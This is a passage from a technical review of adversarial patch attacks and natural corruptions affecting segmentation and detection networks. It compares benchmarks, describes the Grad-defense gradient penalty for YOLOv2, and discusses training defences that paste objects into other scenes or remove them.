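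These results are good news for anyone who runs a real-time segmentation network, but they are weaker evidence about long-range dependence in general. Real-time networks usually have fewer modules that gather context, and a billboard fills only a small part of the view. The attacks may also have been too weak at a distance, since Rossolini and colleagues found that the standard cross-entropy objective is less effective on pixels far from the patch. The two groups' different results with printed patches are compatible, because it is much easier to attack with a pattern on the road near a vehicle than with a poster at the side of the street.

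### Repeated attacks on the pixels that survive

The largest comparison so far is by Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (2026). They tested 14 pretrained segmentation models on the 500 Cityscapes validation images and calculated separate scores for the pixels inside and outside the changed region:

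inside accuracy = correct pixels in M / all pixels in M

outside accuracy = correct pixels not in M / all pixels not in M

For attacks, they report accuracy outside the attacked region, since nearly any model fails inside it. They also use a relative error, (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) / clean accuracy, with both accuracies measured over the same pixels.

They argue that a single attack understates how vulnerable a segmentation network is, because it has to raise the error at thousands of pixels at once and the pattern that works for one group may not work for another. In one example, they attacked road, sky and car pixels separately from the same 100 × 100 square, and each attack produced a different pattern of errors. An attack on all classes together gave almost the same result as the attack on road, possibly because most of the image was road.

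Their method repeats the attack from the same region while changing its targets:

1. Attack all the pixels that the model labels correctly on the clean image.
2. Remove from the target set every pixel that the attack mislabelled.
3. Run a new attack on the remaining pixels, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. Count a pixel as wrong if at least one of the attacks mislabelled it.

The main test used three attacks of 50 steps each, which changed only a 100 × 100 square at the centre of the image. A transformer-based model (one built around attention) fell from 0.73 accuracy outside the square to 0.25 when the changes were limited to 16/255 of the pixel range, and to 0.17 when the limit was 32/255. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone, a mainly convolutional network, was much more robust. PSPNet's accuracy fell substantially when the square was enlarged to 200 × 200.

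The combined score takes the worst case for each pixel separately, so it may be lower than the accuracy on any single image. Suppose a model labels every pixel correctly without an attack, and each of three patterns causes errors in a different quarter of the image. Accuracy is 75 per cent under each pattern, but the combined score is 25 per cent. The combined score is the right one for judging whether an attacker could hide a particular pedestrian, but it overstates how much of the scene one patch can disrupt at a time.

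The relative error of SegFormer, the transformer family in the benchmark, rose from about 0.6 after one attack with a 200 × 200 square to about 0.95 after five. If the clean accuracy were 0.73, accuracy under attack would be about 0.29 and 0.04, respectively. Using more steps per attack, up to 250, also increased the error. The models kept roughly the same order with 50 steps, so the short attacks are adequate for comparing models but not for estimating how low their accuracy can go.

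Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues then moved the square from the centre to the bottom-left corner. The transformers were almost as vulnerable there. The effect of position varied more among the convolutional models, but the corner attack remained effective on some of them. The relative error differed between the two positions by only about 0.05 for BiSeNet with a ResNet-101 backbone and 0.06 for PSPNet.

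### Natural corruption reverses the ranking

The same study also tested non-adversarial corruptions. It divided each image into 256 × 256 pixel squares and corrupted each square with a probability of one half. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models at the highest severity tested.

| Model | Clean | Noise, inside | Noise, outside | Snow, inside | Snow, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
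| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 77.7 | 21.1 | 74.5 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 80.6 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 22.3 | 66.1 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 15.6 | 59.8 | 11.6 | 60.4 |
| BiSeNet-ResNet-101 | 82.3 | 22.4 | 70.7 | 19.8 | 68.2 |
| BiSeNet-ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 21.5 | 62.4 | 19.7 | 62.0 |
| BiSeNet-X39 | 70.6 | 12.1 | 43.4 | 20.6 | 51.3 |

Under Gaussian noise, SegFormer-B1 lost about 3 points outside the noisy squares, while DeepLabV3-ResNet lost more than 22. But DeepLabV3-ResNet was much harder to attack with an optimised pattern. A defence tuned only against such patterns could therefore leave a model worse at handling a dirty lens or a failing sensor.

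If noise has destroyed the evidence at a pixel inside a corrupted square, the model can only label that pixel using context from elsewhere in the image. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest that attention lets the transformers use clean regions in this way. The results for noise fit this explanation, since SegFormer-B1 was more than twice as accurate inside the square as DeepLabV3-ResNet. The results for snow fit less well, because SegFormer-B1 had no advantage inside the snow, although it had the same access to clean regions. Its features may instead tolerate noise better than those of the other models.

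Pixels outside the corrupted squares still have all of their local evidence, so a model needs much less context there. A strictly local model would lose nothing at any pixel whose window contained no corruption. SegFormer-B1 loses little outside the squares, which shows that a model can have access to a distant region without being misled much by it. This is possibly because a transformer computes its attention weights from the image and can give a noisy region little weight. An attacker can optimise a pattern to attract attention, whereas random noise is not optimised to do so. This explanation would account for both results, but the benchmark did not test it.

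Training a model to use distant regions less should protect its predictions outside a corrupted region against both patches and noise. It will probably make predictions inside the region worse, because only distant evidence is left there. A single accuracy score for the whole image might not show this tradeoff.

The outside scores also include many pixels close to the corruption. A full-size Cityscapes image contains only 32 of these squares, and about half of any clean square's neighbours are corrupted. Some of DeepLabV3-ResNet's 22-point loss may come from ordinary short-range effects near the squares' borders. Scoring pixels separately by their distance from the corruption would show how much.

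### Why these comparisons don't isolate the receptive field

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute vulnerability to patches to global attention, and say that small receptive fields prevent it. Their benchmark does not establish this, because the models differ in their backbones and many other details, and the benchmark did not measure their effective receptive fields. They also point out that their convolutional models contain attention mechanisms.

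Other factors can also matter a lot. The three BiSeNet models share a segmentation design, but their accuracy on pixels outside severe noise ranges from 43.4 to 70.7 per cent depending on the backbone. That 27-point spread is wider than the gap of about 20 points between SegFormer-B1 and DeepLabV3-ResNet. The BiSeNet models' clean accuracies already differ by 12 points, which explains part of the spread, but the smallest model also lost a much larger share of its accuracy under noise.

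Nakka and Salzmann's comparison is better controlled because four of their five networks share a ResNet backbone. But adding pooling or attention changes the number of parameters and how the network combines features, along with the reach of each prediction. Large-kernel convolutional networks would help separate the effect of reach from that of attention, because they gather distant information without attention. A trained defence allows the cleanest test, because it changes only the training and keeps the architecture fixed.

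Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of model by averaging the outputs of a convolutional model f₁ and a SegFormer f₂:

g = γ f₁ + (1 − γ) f₂

They attacked the combined model directly, with five attacks per image. At γ = 0.4, the combined model kept most of the convolutional model's resistance to patches and had significantly lower error under noise, without losing clean accuracy. The formula and the description of the results are inconsistent about which model a larger γ favours, so the best weighting is uncertain. But the experiment suggests that a combined model can resist both patches and noise to some extent, though it requires running two networks.

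### A test protocol for trained defences

The following tests can be used to check whether training has made a segmentation network depend less on distant regions, and they address the problems above.

1. Train the same architecture with and without the defence, on the same data and with several random seeds. Report clean accuracy for both versions.
2. Optimise new patches against every trained model, and let the attacker use full knowledge of the defence. Keep all pixel values valid, and include a random patch of the same size as a control.
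3. Place patches at the centre, in the corners and in the blocks that a sparsity penalty selects. Use several sizes, because PSPNet's vulnerability increased abruptly with patch size.
4. Repeat each attack on the pixels that are still correct, with more steps and new starting patterns until the results stop getting worse. Report the strongest single patch as well as the combined score.
5. Run at least one attack that does not use the model's gradients.
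6. Report the share of initially correct pixels that become wrong, grouped by distance from the patch. Keep the patch area constant as the distance changes.
7. Apply noise, blur, snow and brightness changes to part of the image, and report accuracy inside and outside that part separately.

The fifth test is especially important for defences that penalise gradients. In the gated example, projected gradient descent would start from a gradient of zero and never change the distant region, so the model would seem perfectly robust. A gradient-free attack instead tries changes to the patch and keeps those that increase the error. Small changes would fail here too, because the output doesn't respond until "far" exceeds 10. The search therefore needs to try very different patterns, including patches that succeeded against the undefended model. If any of these does more damage than the gradient attack,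 the gradient attack's score is little evidence of robustness.

For natural corruptions, it is most useful to compare the same network with and without the defence. Suppose the defence raises accuracy on pixels outside the noise from 60 to 70 per cent and lowers it on pixels inside from 40 to 25. If noise covers half of the image, overall accuracy falls from 50 to 47.5 per cent. If noise covers only a tenth and these accuracies stay the same, overall accuracy rises from 58 to 65.5 per cent. Whether the defence helps would then depend on how much of the image is usually corrupted, so the test should cover several proportions.

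## Penalising gradients from outside the object during training

If the share of an output's gradient that lies far away shows how much the output depends on distant regions, training can try to lower that share. Saha and colleagues did this for the object detector YOLOv2 and called the method Grad-defense. They presented it at a CVPR 2020 workshop, and their work still appears to be the only test of such a penalty against patches that don't touch the object.

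### Earlier penalties on gradients

Researchers penalised gradients long before anyone worried about patches. According to *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Drucker and Le Cun introduced the technique in 1992 as "double backpropagation". The modern version trains a network to minimise

H(y, ŷ) + λ ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖₂²

where H is the cross-entropy between the true label y and the prediction ŷ, ∇ₓH is its gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This penalty covers all pixels equally, so it makes the model less sensitive to the object as well as to the background.

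*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) made the penalty selective. A person marks the irrelevant parts of a training input, and the loss penalises only the gradients there. For one input, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) writes the penalty as

Σ_d (M_d × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

where M_d equals 1 if the input value x_d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The main aim was to stop models from relying on coincidences in the training data, although the 2017 paper mentions adversarial examples as a possible application.

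Detection datasets suit this approach well because every object already has a bounding box, so a training loss can treat everything outside the box as irrelevant without extra annotation.

### The Grad-defense loss

For an object in a training image, let y be the score that the detector gives to the object's category. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation (the output value) of channel k at location (i, j) in some intermediate layer. Grad-defense first computes, at every location,

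Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ |∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ|

This measures how strongly the score responds to small changes in the features at that location. The method then divides by the total over all locations and adds up the shares inside the object's box B:

L_grad = − Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ in B Gᵢⱼ / Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ Gᵢⱼ

L_grad is −1 if all of the gradient lies inside the box and 0 if none does. It equals S − 1, where S is the outside share from the measuring procedure, calculated with the box instead of a radius and a layer of features instead of the pixels. Saha and colleagues use YOLOv2's 16th layer and add L_grad to the ordinary detection loss with a weight of 1.0.

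*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) describes the method as measuring dependence with Grad-CAM, a technique for drawing heat maps of what a network uses. Grad-CAM is related to the formula above, but it multiplies the activations by weights derived from the gradients and then drops negative values. The formula uses only the gradients and keeps both signs, so it also counts the features that lower the score.

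Dividing by the total also makes the weight easier to set, because raw gradient sizes vary greatly between models. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports an average gradient size of 3,892 for an ordinarily trained image classifier and 37 for an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. A penalty on the raw size could therefore be much larger than the main loss early in training and negligible later, whereas L_grad always lies between −1 and 0. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cites a finding that penalties of this general kind work well when they are about as large as the prediction loss, and that a difference of roughly a factor of ten is still acceptable.

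### An example with four cells

Suppose that the layer has four locations and two channels, and that the object's box covers cells A and B.

| Cell | Position | Gradient, channel 1 | Gradient, channel 2 | G | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | inside | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| B | inside | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | outside | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| D | outside | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The inside share is 0.6, so L_grad is −0.6. Without the absolute values, the two channels at C would partly cancel and C would count for 1 instead of 3.

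Training can lower this loss in two ways. If it halves the gradients at C and D, the outside total falls from 4 to 2 and the inside share becomes 6 / 8, or 0.75. If it doubles the gradients at A and B, the inside total rises from 6 to 12 and the share becomes 12 / 16, which is also 0.75. The loss is the same in both cases, but only the first change makes the score less sensitive to the features outside the box.

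### The cost of differentiating through a gradient

Ordinary training runs the network forwards to compute the loss, then backwards to compute how each weight affects it. Grad-defense must also compute how each weight affects G, which is itself the result of a backward pass. The software therefore has to record the steps of that backward pass and differentiate through them as well, which is why the technique is called double backpropagation.

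Saha and colleagues give no training times. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how much a penalty on pixel gradients slows training for a transformer-based classifier. Ordinary training took two passes through the network and 0.75 seconds per batch. Training with the penalty took five passes and 1.85 seconds, about two and a half times as long. Adversarial training with three attack steps per batch took eight passes and 2.94 seconds.

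*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) states that double backpropagation "does not scale" and instead estimates the penalty with finite differences. A finite difference evaluates the loss at two nearby inputs and divides the change in loss by the distance between them, which avoids differentiating a gradient. The 2024 timings suggest that the full method is now practical for classifiers, at least with one gradient per image. Finite differences could still help when a model has many outputs, though they are better suited to estimating the size of a gradient than the share of it in one region.

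Computing gradients only back to an intermediate layer saves some computation, because the first backward pass doesn't have to reach the pixels. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) tested this on image classifiers in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, using a loss very similar to L_grad. Their "Energy loss" is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside an object's bounding box, where attribution estimates how much each location contributes to the class score. Training was 1.7 times as fast when they applied the loss at an intermediate layer instead of the input, and the attributions at the input were about as concentrated on the objects as when they applied it at the input.

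### What happened to YOLOv2

Saha and colleagues trained YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC with and without the penalty. They then attacked both versions with the 100 × 100 corner patch described earlier, learning new patches for each model.

They used two kinds of patch. A universal patch is a single pattern meant to hide a given category in any image. A per-image patch is optimised for one image. The table gives mAP in per cent.

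| Model | Patch | Clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | universal | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Grad-defense | universal | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Undefended | per-image | 76.04 | 55.42 | 20.62 |
| Grad-defense | per-image | 75.83 | 61.31 | 14.52 |

*YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), the paper that introduced YOLOv2, reports a score of 76.8 on PASCAL VOC 2007. The undefended model's clean score is close to that, so the baseline was not unusually weak.

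The penalty raised the score under universal patch attacks by 8.60 points. The patches had lowered the undefended model's score by 20.61 points, so the penalty recovered about 42 per cent of the loss. Clean mAP fell by less than a point, so most of the distant information that the penalty discouraged the model from using seems to have been unnecessary for detecting the objects, at least on this dataset.

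The penalty recovered only about 29 per cent of the loss from per-image patches. In principle, the best per-image patch is at least as damaging as a universal one, since the attacker can always use the universal pattern. Per-image patches lowered the undefended model's score by less than a point more than universal patches did, but they lowered the defended model's score by 3.5 points more. The penalty may have been better at removing weaknesses shared by many images than those specific to one image. If so, a stronger search for patches on each image could reduce the penalty's benefit further.

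Grad-defense made YOLOv2 rely less on distant pixels, but those pixels could still greatly reduce its performance. Even under the weaker attack, a patch that touched none of the objects it hid lowered the defended detector's score by 11 points.

### Why penalising pixels did worse

Saha and colleagues got poor results when they penalised the gradient with respect to pixels instead of features, even though the attacker changes pixels. The model scored 65.80 mAP on clean images and 48.97 under attack. The attacked score is lower than the undefended model's score against either kind of patch.

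This version kept about 74 per cent of its clean score under attack, compared with 73 per cent for the undefended model and 85 per cent for the layer-16 version against universal patches. It lost 11 points of clean mAP and gained almost no relative robustness.

Rao and colleagues found something similar in classifiers. When they applied their loss at the last layer, it concentrated the attributions on the objects in every type of network they tested. When they applied it at the input of an ordinary ResNet-50, the highest inside share they reached was 56 per cent, and classification performance dropped considerably. B-cos, an architecture whose input-level attributions reflect the network's computation more closely, reached 72 per cent with a much smaller drop in performance.

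One possible reason is the ReLU, the max(0, ·) operation from the gated example. In a network of ReLUs, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Training can follow smooth changes in the gradient but can't account for these jumps. To test the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ReLUs and another with GELUs, which are similar but smooth, and penalised the size of the pixel gradient in both. They attacked the classifiers with changes of up to 4/255 of the pixel range.

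| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.3 | 32.6 |

The penalty ruined the classifier when it used ReLUs, but did nearly as well as adversarial training when it used GELUs. The choice of activation made little difference to adversarial training. A gradient to an intermediate layer passes through fewer units that can switch than a gradient to the pixels, which could explain why the layer-16 penalty was easier to train. But the ReLU experiment penalised the size of the gradient on a different task, so it doesn't establish what went wrong in YOLOv2. Still, it suggests repeating the pixel-level test on a detector with smooth activations before giving up on that penalty.

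### A high inside share can hide a large outside gradient

In the four-cell example, halving the outside gradient gave the same loss as doubling the inside gradient. Suppose the detection disappears if its score falls by 1.5, and a patch can change each activation outside the box by up to 0.5. If the score responds linearly, the largest possible fall is 0.5 times the outside total. Halving the outside gradient reduces that fall from 2 to 1, so the detection survives, but doubling the inside gradient leaves it at 2, so the patch can still hide the object.

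This comparison slightly understates how useful the share is, because a model that responds twice as strongly to the object may also give it a higher score. If the score's margin over the threshold grew from 1.5 to 3, the detection would survive in the second case too. The share measures relative dependence, which is enough as long as the margin grows with the inside gradient, but the loss does not require the margin to do so.

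Penalties on gradient size have the opposite weakness. Dividing every class score by 10 cuts the squared gradient of those scores by a factor of 100 without changing which class ranks highest. The ordinary training loss discourages this by rewarding confident predictions, but the penalty itself falls whether the model becomes more local or just less confident. Dividing the outside gradient by the margin before penalising it would avoid both problems, although margins close to zero would need special handling.

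Some evidence suggests that changing the pattern of a gradient can improve robustness even without a direct limit on its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a classifier to align its gradients with a map of the edges in the image, using a cosine similarity loss that ignores the gradient's length. The classifier kept 35 per cent accuracy under small perturbations, compared with 0 per cent for ordinary training, 52 per cent for a penalty on gradient size and 56 per cent for adversarial training. Similar losses on other gradients, such as the gradient of the training loss, did not work well. The experiment used faint changes to the whole image and did not test patches.

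### Distant pixels can enter through features inside the box

Layer 16 already contains information from a neighbourhood around each location. By the chain rule, the effect of a pixel u on the score is

∂y/∂xᵤ = Σᵢⱼₖ (∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) × (∂Aᵏᵢⱼ / ∂xᵤ)

Grad-defense acts directly on the first factor but doesn't limit the second, which describes how far each feature reaches across the image. If a feature 10 pixels inside the box responds to pixels up to 50 pixels away, it can carry information from up to 40 pixels outside the box, even when L_grad has reached its ideal value of −1. Training could in theory make this worse, because the model can satisfy the penalty by moving contextual information into the box before layer 16, without depending on that information any less.

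Earlier layers have smaller receptive fields, so a penalty there would leave a smaller gap, but it would also be closer to the pixel-level version that failed. Saha and colleagues' two results suggest that the best layer is somewhere between the pixels and the output, and that it may differ between architectures.

The corner patch is a comparatively easy test because, for most objects, the corner is farther away than the features near the edge of the box can reach. A patch beside a pedestrian could directly change features inside the pedestrian's box. The penalty covers all locations outside the box, so it might well help against patches elsewhere, but a test with a single position can't show how the benefit changes with distance.

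### Small gradients and large patches

In the gated example, a gradient penalty could not affect a dependence that was inactive on every natural image. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats the older and broader objection that penalising sensitivity to tiny changes constrains a model only very near the training examples.

Even in a perfectly linear model, a small gradient would offer limited protection against a patch, because a patch can change many values by a large amount. A 100 × 100 colour patch contains 30,000 values. Suppose the score's gradient with respect to each is 0.001. Changing every value by 4/255 of the pixel range in the most harmful direction moves the score by about 0.5, while changing them by half the range moves it by 15. Success against faint perturbations, as in the experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence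 of robustness to patches.

Gradients can be higher inside an object's box than outside it even without a penalty like this one. *DPAttack* (2020) found this pattern in two standard detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, when it plotted the gradient of an attack's loss. The successful corner attacks on YOLOv2 may therefore exploit a fairly small part of the total gradient.

### Attacks that the experiment left out

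Saha and colleagues optimised their patches against the defended model, but they did not design an attack around the penalty. This matters because the attack relies on gradients, which the defence changes. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* notes that several defences based on small gradients later turned out to suffer from gradient obfuscation, where harmful changes to the image still exist but the gradient no longer helps an attacker find them.

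Grad-defense may be less prone to this than older methods, because it doesn't push the whole gradient towards zero. The universal patches also still cost the defended model 11 points, so the gradients were clearly useful to the attacker.An attack designed around the penalty would exploit the mixing of pixels before layer 16. Instead of lowering the class score from the start, it would first look for a patch that changes the features inside the box as much as possible, by maximising

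Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ in B ‖Aᵢⱼ(x′) − Aᵢⱼ(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x′ the image with the patch, and Aᵢⱼ the list of all activations at one location. It would then continue from that patch with the usual objective. The first stage doesn't use the gradient that Grad-defense alters, so it could find a route that the ordinary attack misses. It could work only on objects close enough for the patch to reach their features.

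Grad-defense penalises the distant gradient of the class score, so objectness could still depend on the whole image. This leaves another gap, because a low objectness score can make a detection disappear just as a low class score can. Saha and colleagues ran several tests only on the undefended detector: attacks on objectness, attacks that aim for a particular wrong category, smaller patches, and KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. Adding a second share for objectness would be easy, but would require computing another gradient.

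### Whether predictions follow the gradients

Most of the evidence on similar penalties comes from image classifiers, where the aim is usually to make the model work on unfamiliar backgrounds. Rao and colleagues used a dataset whose training images show every land bird on land and every waterbird on water. In the test images, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds. They applied the Energy loss to a B-cos network, using bounding boxes for 1 per cent of the training images. Accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land rose from 43.4 to 56.1 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 68.7 to 71.2 per cent.

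Training with a loss on where a model's evidence lies can change what the model predicts. On ordinary photographs, however, Rao and colleagues mostly found a trade-off between classifying well and concentrating on the object. They point out that ordinary test images contain the same contextual clues as the training images, so a model that gives them up has a harder task.

Other studies found a weaker link between where attributions fall and how robust a model is. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) tested several methods that train networks to ignore features outside a region marked by an expert. The methods improved accuracy on shifted data, but the size of the improvement did not correspond strongly to how well they moved attributions into the region. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*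 (2026), a ResNet-50 trained to attend to objects had attribution maps that closely covered the object, yet it predicted the class that went with the background in training. Some of the methods in that comparison did worse than ordinary training. The paper suggests that training improved their attribution maps without improving the models because the maps did not describe the models accurately.

Grad-defense's loss is almost the same quantity as the outside share that researchers use to measure locality. A good outside share after this training is therefore weak evidence of locality, because the network may have found a way to improve the score without becoming more local. Replacing distant regions and attacking them are better tests, since the loss does not directly optimise either result. Saha and colleagues' strongest evidence is therefore the higher mAP under attack.

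### Applying the loss to segmentation

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested this kind of penalty on a segmentation network. Among recent papers on related problems, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) defends segmentation networks by training them on attacked images. *PBCAT* (2025) does the same for object detectors, with patches placed inside the objects' boxes. *Learning To Focus* (2026) does penalise attributions outside a mask, but in medical image classifiers. How Grad-defense would work for segmentation therefore has to be inferred.

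The formula itself needs little change. For an output pixel i, let sᵢ be the score of its true class, and let Gᵢ(u) be the absolute gradient of sᵢ at location u in the chosen layer, added up over channels. With a sample P of output pixels and an allowed region N(i) for each, the loss is

L_loc = − (1/|P|) Σ over i in P of [ Σ over u in N(i) of Gᵢ(u) / Σ over all u of Gᵢ(u) ]

Choosing N(i) is harder than in detection. A fixed radius around the pixel is simple and limits the distance directly, but it gives a bus and a traffic light the same window. The labelled segment that contains the pixel adapts to the size of the object. This works for a car but not for road or sky, whose segments can stretch across the whole image. A patch on the road would then be inside the allowed region of every road pixel. A reasonable compromise is to use the object's segment plus a margin for countable things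 such as cars and people, and a radius for everything else. The margin probably doesn't have to be exact, because Rao and colleagues' results with the Energy loss hardly changed when they enlarged their training boxes by up to 50 per cent.

The choice of layer also matters more. In PSPNet, a penalty applied after the pooling module would have no effect on the pooled information, which is already part of the features at pixel i. The penalty has to act on a layer before the pooling. Suppose the local path contributes a total gradient of 1, all inside N(i), and global pooling contributes another 0.5, spread evenly over 64 × 64 cells. If N(i) covers 1 per cent of the cells, the outside share is 0.495 / 1.5, or 33 per cent. The share is this large because it includes the gradients from all the distant cells, although each contributes only about 0.0001.

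The penalty is harder to apply to transformers because attention can mix distant locations in every block. Only the input and the first layer of features come before all of the mixing, so penalising gradients there would be close to the pixel-level penalty that failed on YOLOv2. Many transformers use smooth activations, so the penalty may not fail on them for the same reason.

### Keeping the cost down

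A segmentation network has thousands of outputs per image, each with its own gradient, whereas a detector has a few objects. For an image of 512 × 1024 pixels and an output stride of 8, there are 64 × 128 = 8,192 outputs before the final upsampling. If one gradient adds three passes to the usual two, as in the classifier timings, and each further gradient adds three more, then eight sampled pixels would need about 26 passes per batch, 13 times as many as ordinary training.

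Sampling one or two pixels per image is more realistic. Rao and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem because their images often contained several classes. They sampled one class per image in each batch and still got good results. For segmentation, it makes sense to sample vulnerable pixels more often. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* reports that attacks on pixels with a confidence of 1 have very little effect, and that foreground pixels near boundaries make better targets. Some samples should still come from object interiors, because those pixels have enough local evidence to be classified without context.

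A single backward pass can also cover many pixels if they share the same allowed region. Adding up their scores and differentiating the sum is cheap, but gradients of opposite sign cancel. Random signs solve this. Multiply each score sᵢ by εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let gᵢ be the gradient of sᵢ with respect to one distant feature. Then the expected square of the combined gradient is

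E[(Σᵢ εᵢgᵢ)²] = Σᵢ gᵢ²

because the products of different pixels' gradients average to zero. For two pixels with gradients of 2 and −2, the plain sum is always 0. With random signs, the combined gradient is 0 half of the time and 4 or −4 otherwise, so its average square is 8, which equals 2² + (−2)². This gives an estimate of the squared gradient for a whole car in one pass. The estimate is noisy, and a share computed from it is slightly biased because it divides one noisy number by another, but averaging over many batches should reduce the noise.

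The penalty should probably start late. *Learning To Focus* trains on the main task alone at first, then gradually increases the weight of its penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that gradient sizes changed drastically at the start of training, and that a low initial learning rate was extremely important. The share of the gradient outside the object is less sensitive to such changes in size, but an untrained network's gradients are a poor guide to which regions it will eventually use.

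PSPNet would be a good first model to test, because in Nakka and Salzmann's experiments it was more accurate than the FCN but much easier to attack from a distance. If the penalty made PSPNet nearly as resistant as the FCN and kept most of its lead in clean mIoU, it would do what removing the pooling module can't. If PSPNet lost that lead, the FCN would be the better choice, since it would offer similar accuracy and resistance without the extra computation during training.

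## Changing the training images: pasted objects, removed context and adversarial patches

Another approach changes the training images so that distant content no longer helps predict the label. Unlike a gradient penalty, this leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not require differentiating through a gradient. It also works with any architecture.

Let y be an object's category, "near" the evidence on the object itself and "far" the rest of the scene. In ordinary photographs, far carries information about y, because boats usually appear on water and cars on roads. If each object instead appears in a randomly chosen scene, then

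P(y | near, far) = P(y | near)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the best model for such data ignores the distant region. But the equation applies only to scenes like those in the training set. An adversarial patch may be unlike anything in that set, so the model could respond to it as strongly as before. The gated example has the same problem, since its distant term stays at zero on every natural image. Training on adversarial patches is meant to address this problem.

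### Pasting objects into unrelated scenes

Saha and colleagues tested pasting on YOLOv2 against the same corner patches they had used on Grad-defense. They took two random images from the PASCAL VOC training data, cropped an annotated object from the first and pasted it at the same position in the second. They blurred the pasted object's edge, deleted the annotations of objects it covered, and kept those of objects it didn't overlap. Then they trained the detector on the new images.

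The resulting model scored 65.67 mAP on clean images and 60.35 under attack by universal patches. The attack lowered its score by 5.3 points, compared with 20.6 for the undefended detector and 11.3 for Grad-defense. But its clean score was 11 points below the undefended detector's, so under attack it scored only 4 points higher than that detector and 4.5 points lower than Grad-defense.

The averages hide large differences between categories. The table gives AP in per cent.

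| Category | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Pasted objects, clean | Pasted objects, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.25 | 29.66 | 79.93 | 70.81 |
| Train | 87.59 | 42.07 | 76.84 | 63.98 |
| Bird | 77.19 | 39.70 | 59.53 | 45.84 |
| Potted plant | 56.82 | 46.17 | 38.90 | 37.42 |
| Chair | 64.92 | 58.28 | 44.51 | 36.89 |

For aeroplanes, the method raised the score under attack by 41 points, to well above the 50.90 that Grad-defense reached, without lowering the score on clean images. Aeroplanes usually appear against sky or a runway, so the undefended detector may have relied heavily on those surroundings even though it didn't need them. For chairs and potted plants, the model trained on pasted objects did worse under attack than the undefended detector, because it had already lost so much accuracy on clean images.

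Losing context probably doesn't explain the whole 11-point drop on clean images, since Grad-defense also discouraged the use of context and lost less than a point. The pasted images may be part of the problem. PASCAL VOC's detection annotations are boxes, so a crop probably includes a rectangle of its old background with a blurred border. A detector could learn to rely on that border, which real photographs don't have. Training on a mix of pasted and ordinary images might recover some of the accuracy, though it would also make context useful again.

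Segmentation datasets allow cleaner cuts because their annotations follow each object's outline. *ObjectAug* (2021) uses these outlines to separate objects from the background, alter them individually and put them back. It fills the remaining gaps with plausible content, a step called inpainting. Because the objects return to their own scenes, this does little to break the link between an object and its surroundings, but the same tools could place the objects in other scenes.

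### Removing objects that usually appear together

Pasting an object into another image changes its whole setting. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) instead removed one object from a scene and kept the rest. They used the edited images to measure how much a segmentation network depends on context and to train it to depend on context less.

They worked with ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, and UperNet, a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 backbone. To remove an object, they slightly enlarged its annotated outline, deleted everything inside and filled the hole with an inpainting network. They removed only objects that covered less than 30 per cent of the image, and never removed categories such as road and sky, which are too large to inpaint well. The inpainting network had no access to the segmentation network, so it could not learn to fill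 holes in ways that caused segmentation errors.

For a category i and a removed category j, they computed

AR(i, j) = images in which removing j changes the IoU of i by at least α / images that contain both

where α is a fixed threshold. Removing cars affected the road in 21 per cent of images and the sidewalk in 22 per cent. The network seemed to use cars to tell the two surfaces apart, and in one example it found a sidewalk that didn't exist once the car was gone.

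Some of these dependences are reasonable. Removing a plant affected the model's prediction for its pot in 50 per cent of images, but an empty pot does look like a bin. For most pairs of categories, removing one object had little effect on the other. Shetty and colleagues take this as evidence that the effects they did find came from removing the objects, because flaws in the inpainting would have affected every category.

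AR resembles the replacement test for locality, except that it doesn't measure distance. A car is usually on the road and close to the sidewalk, so the 21 and 22 per cent figures include short-range effects. Shetty and colleagues report that removing a small object could drastically change the labels in a region far away, but they don't count how often this happened.

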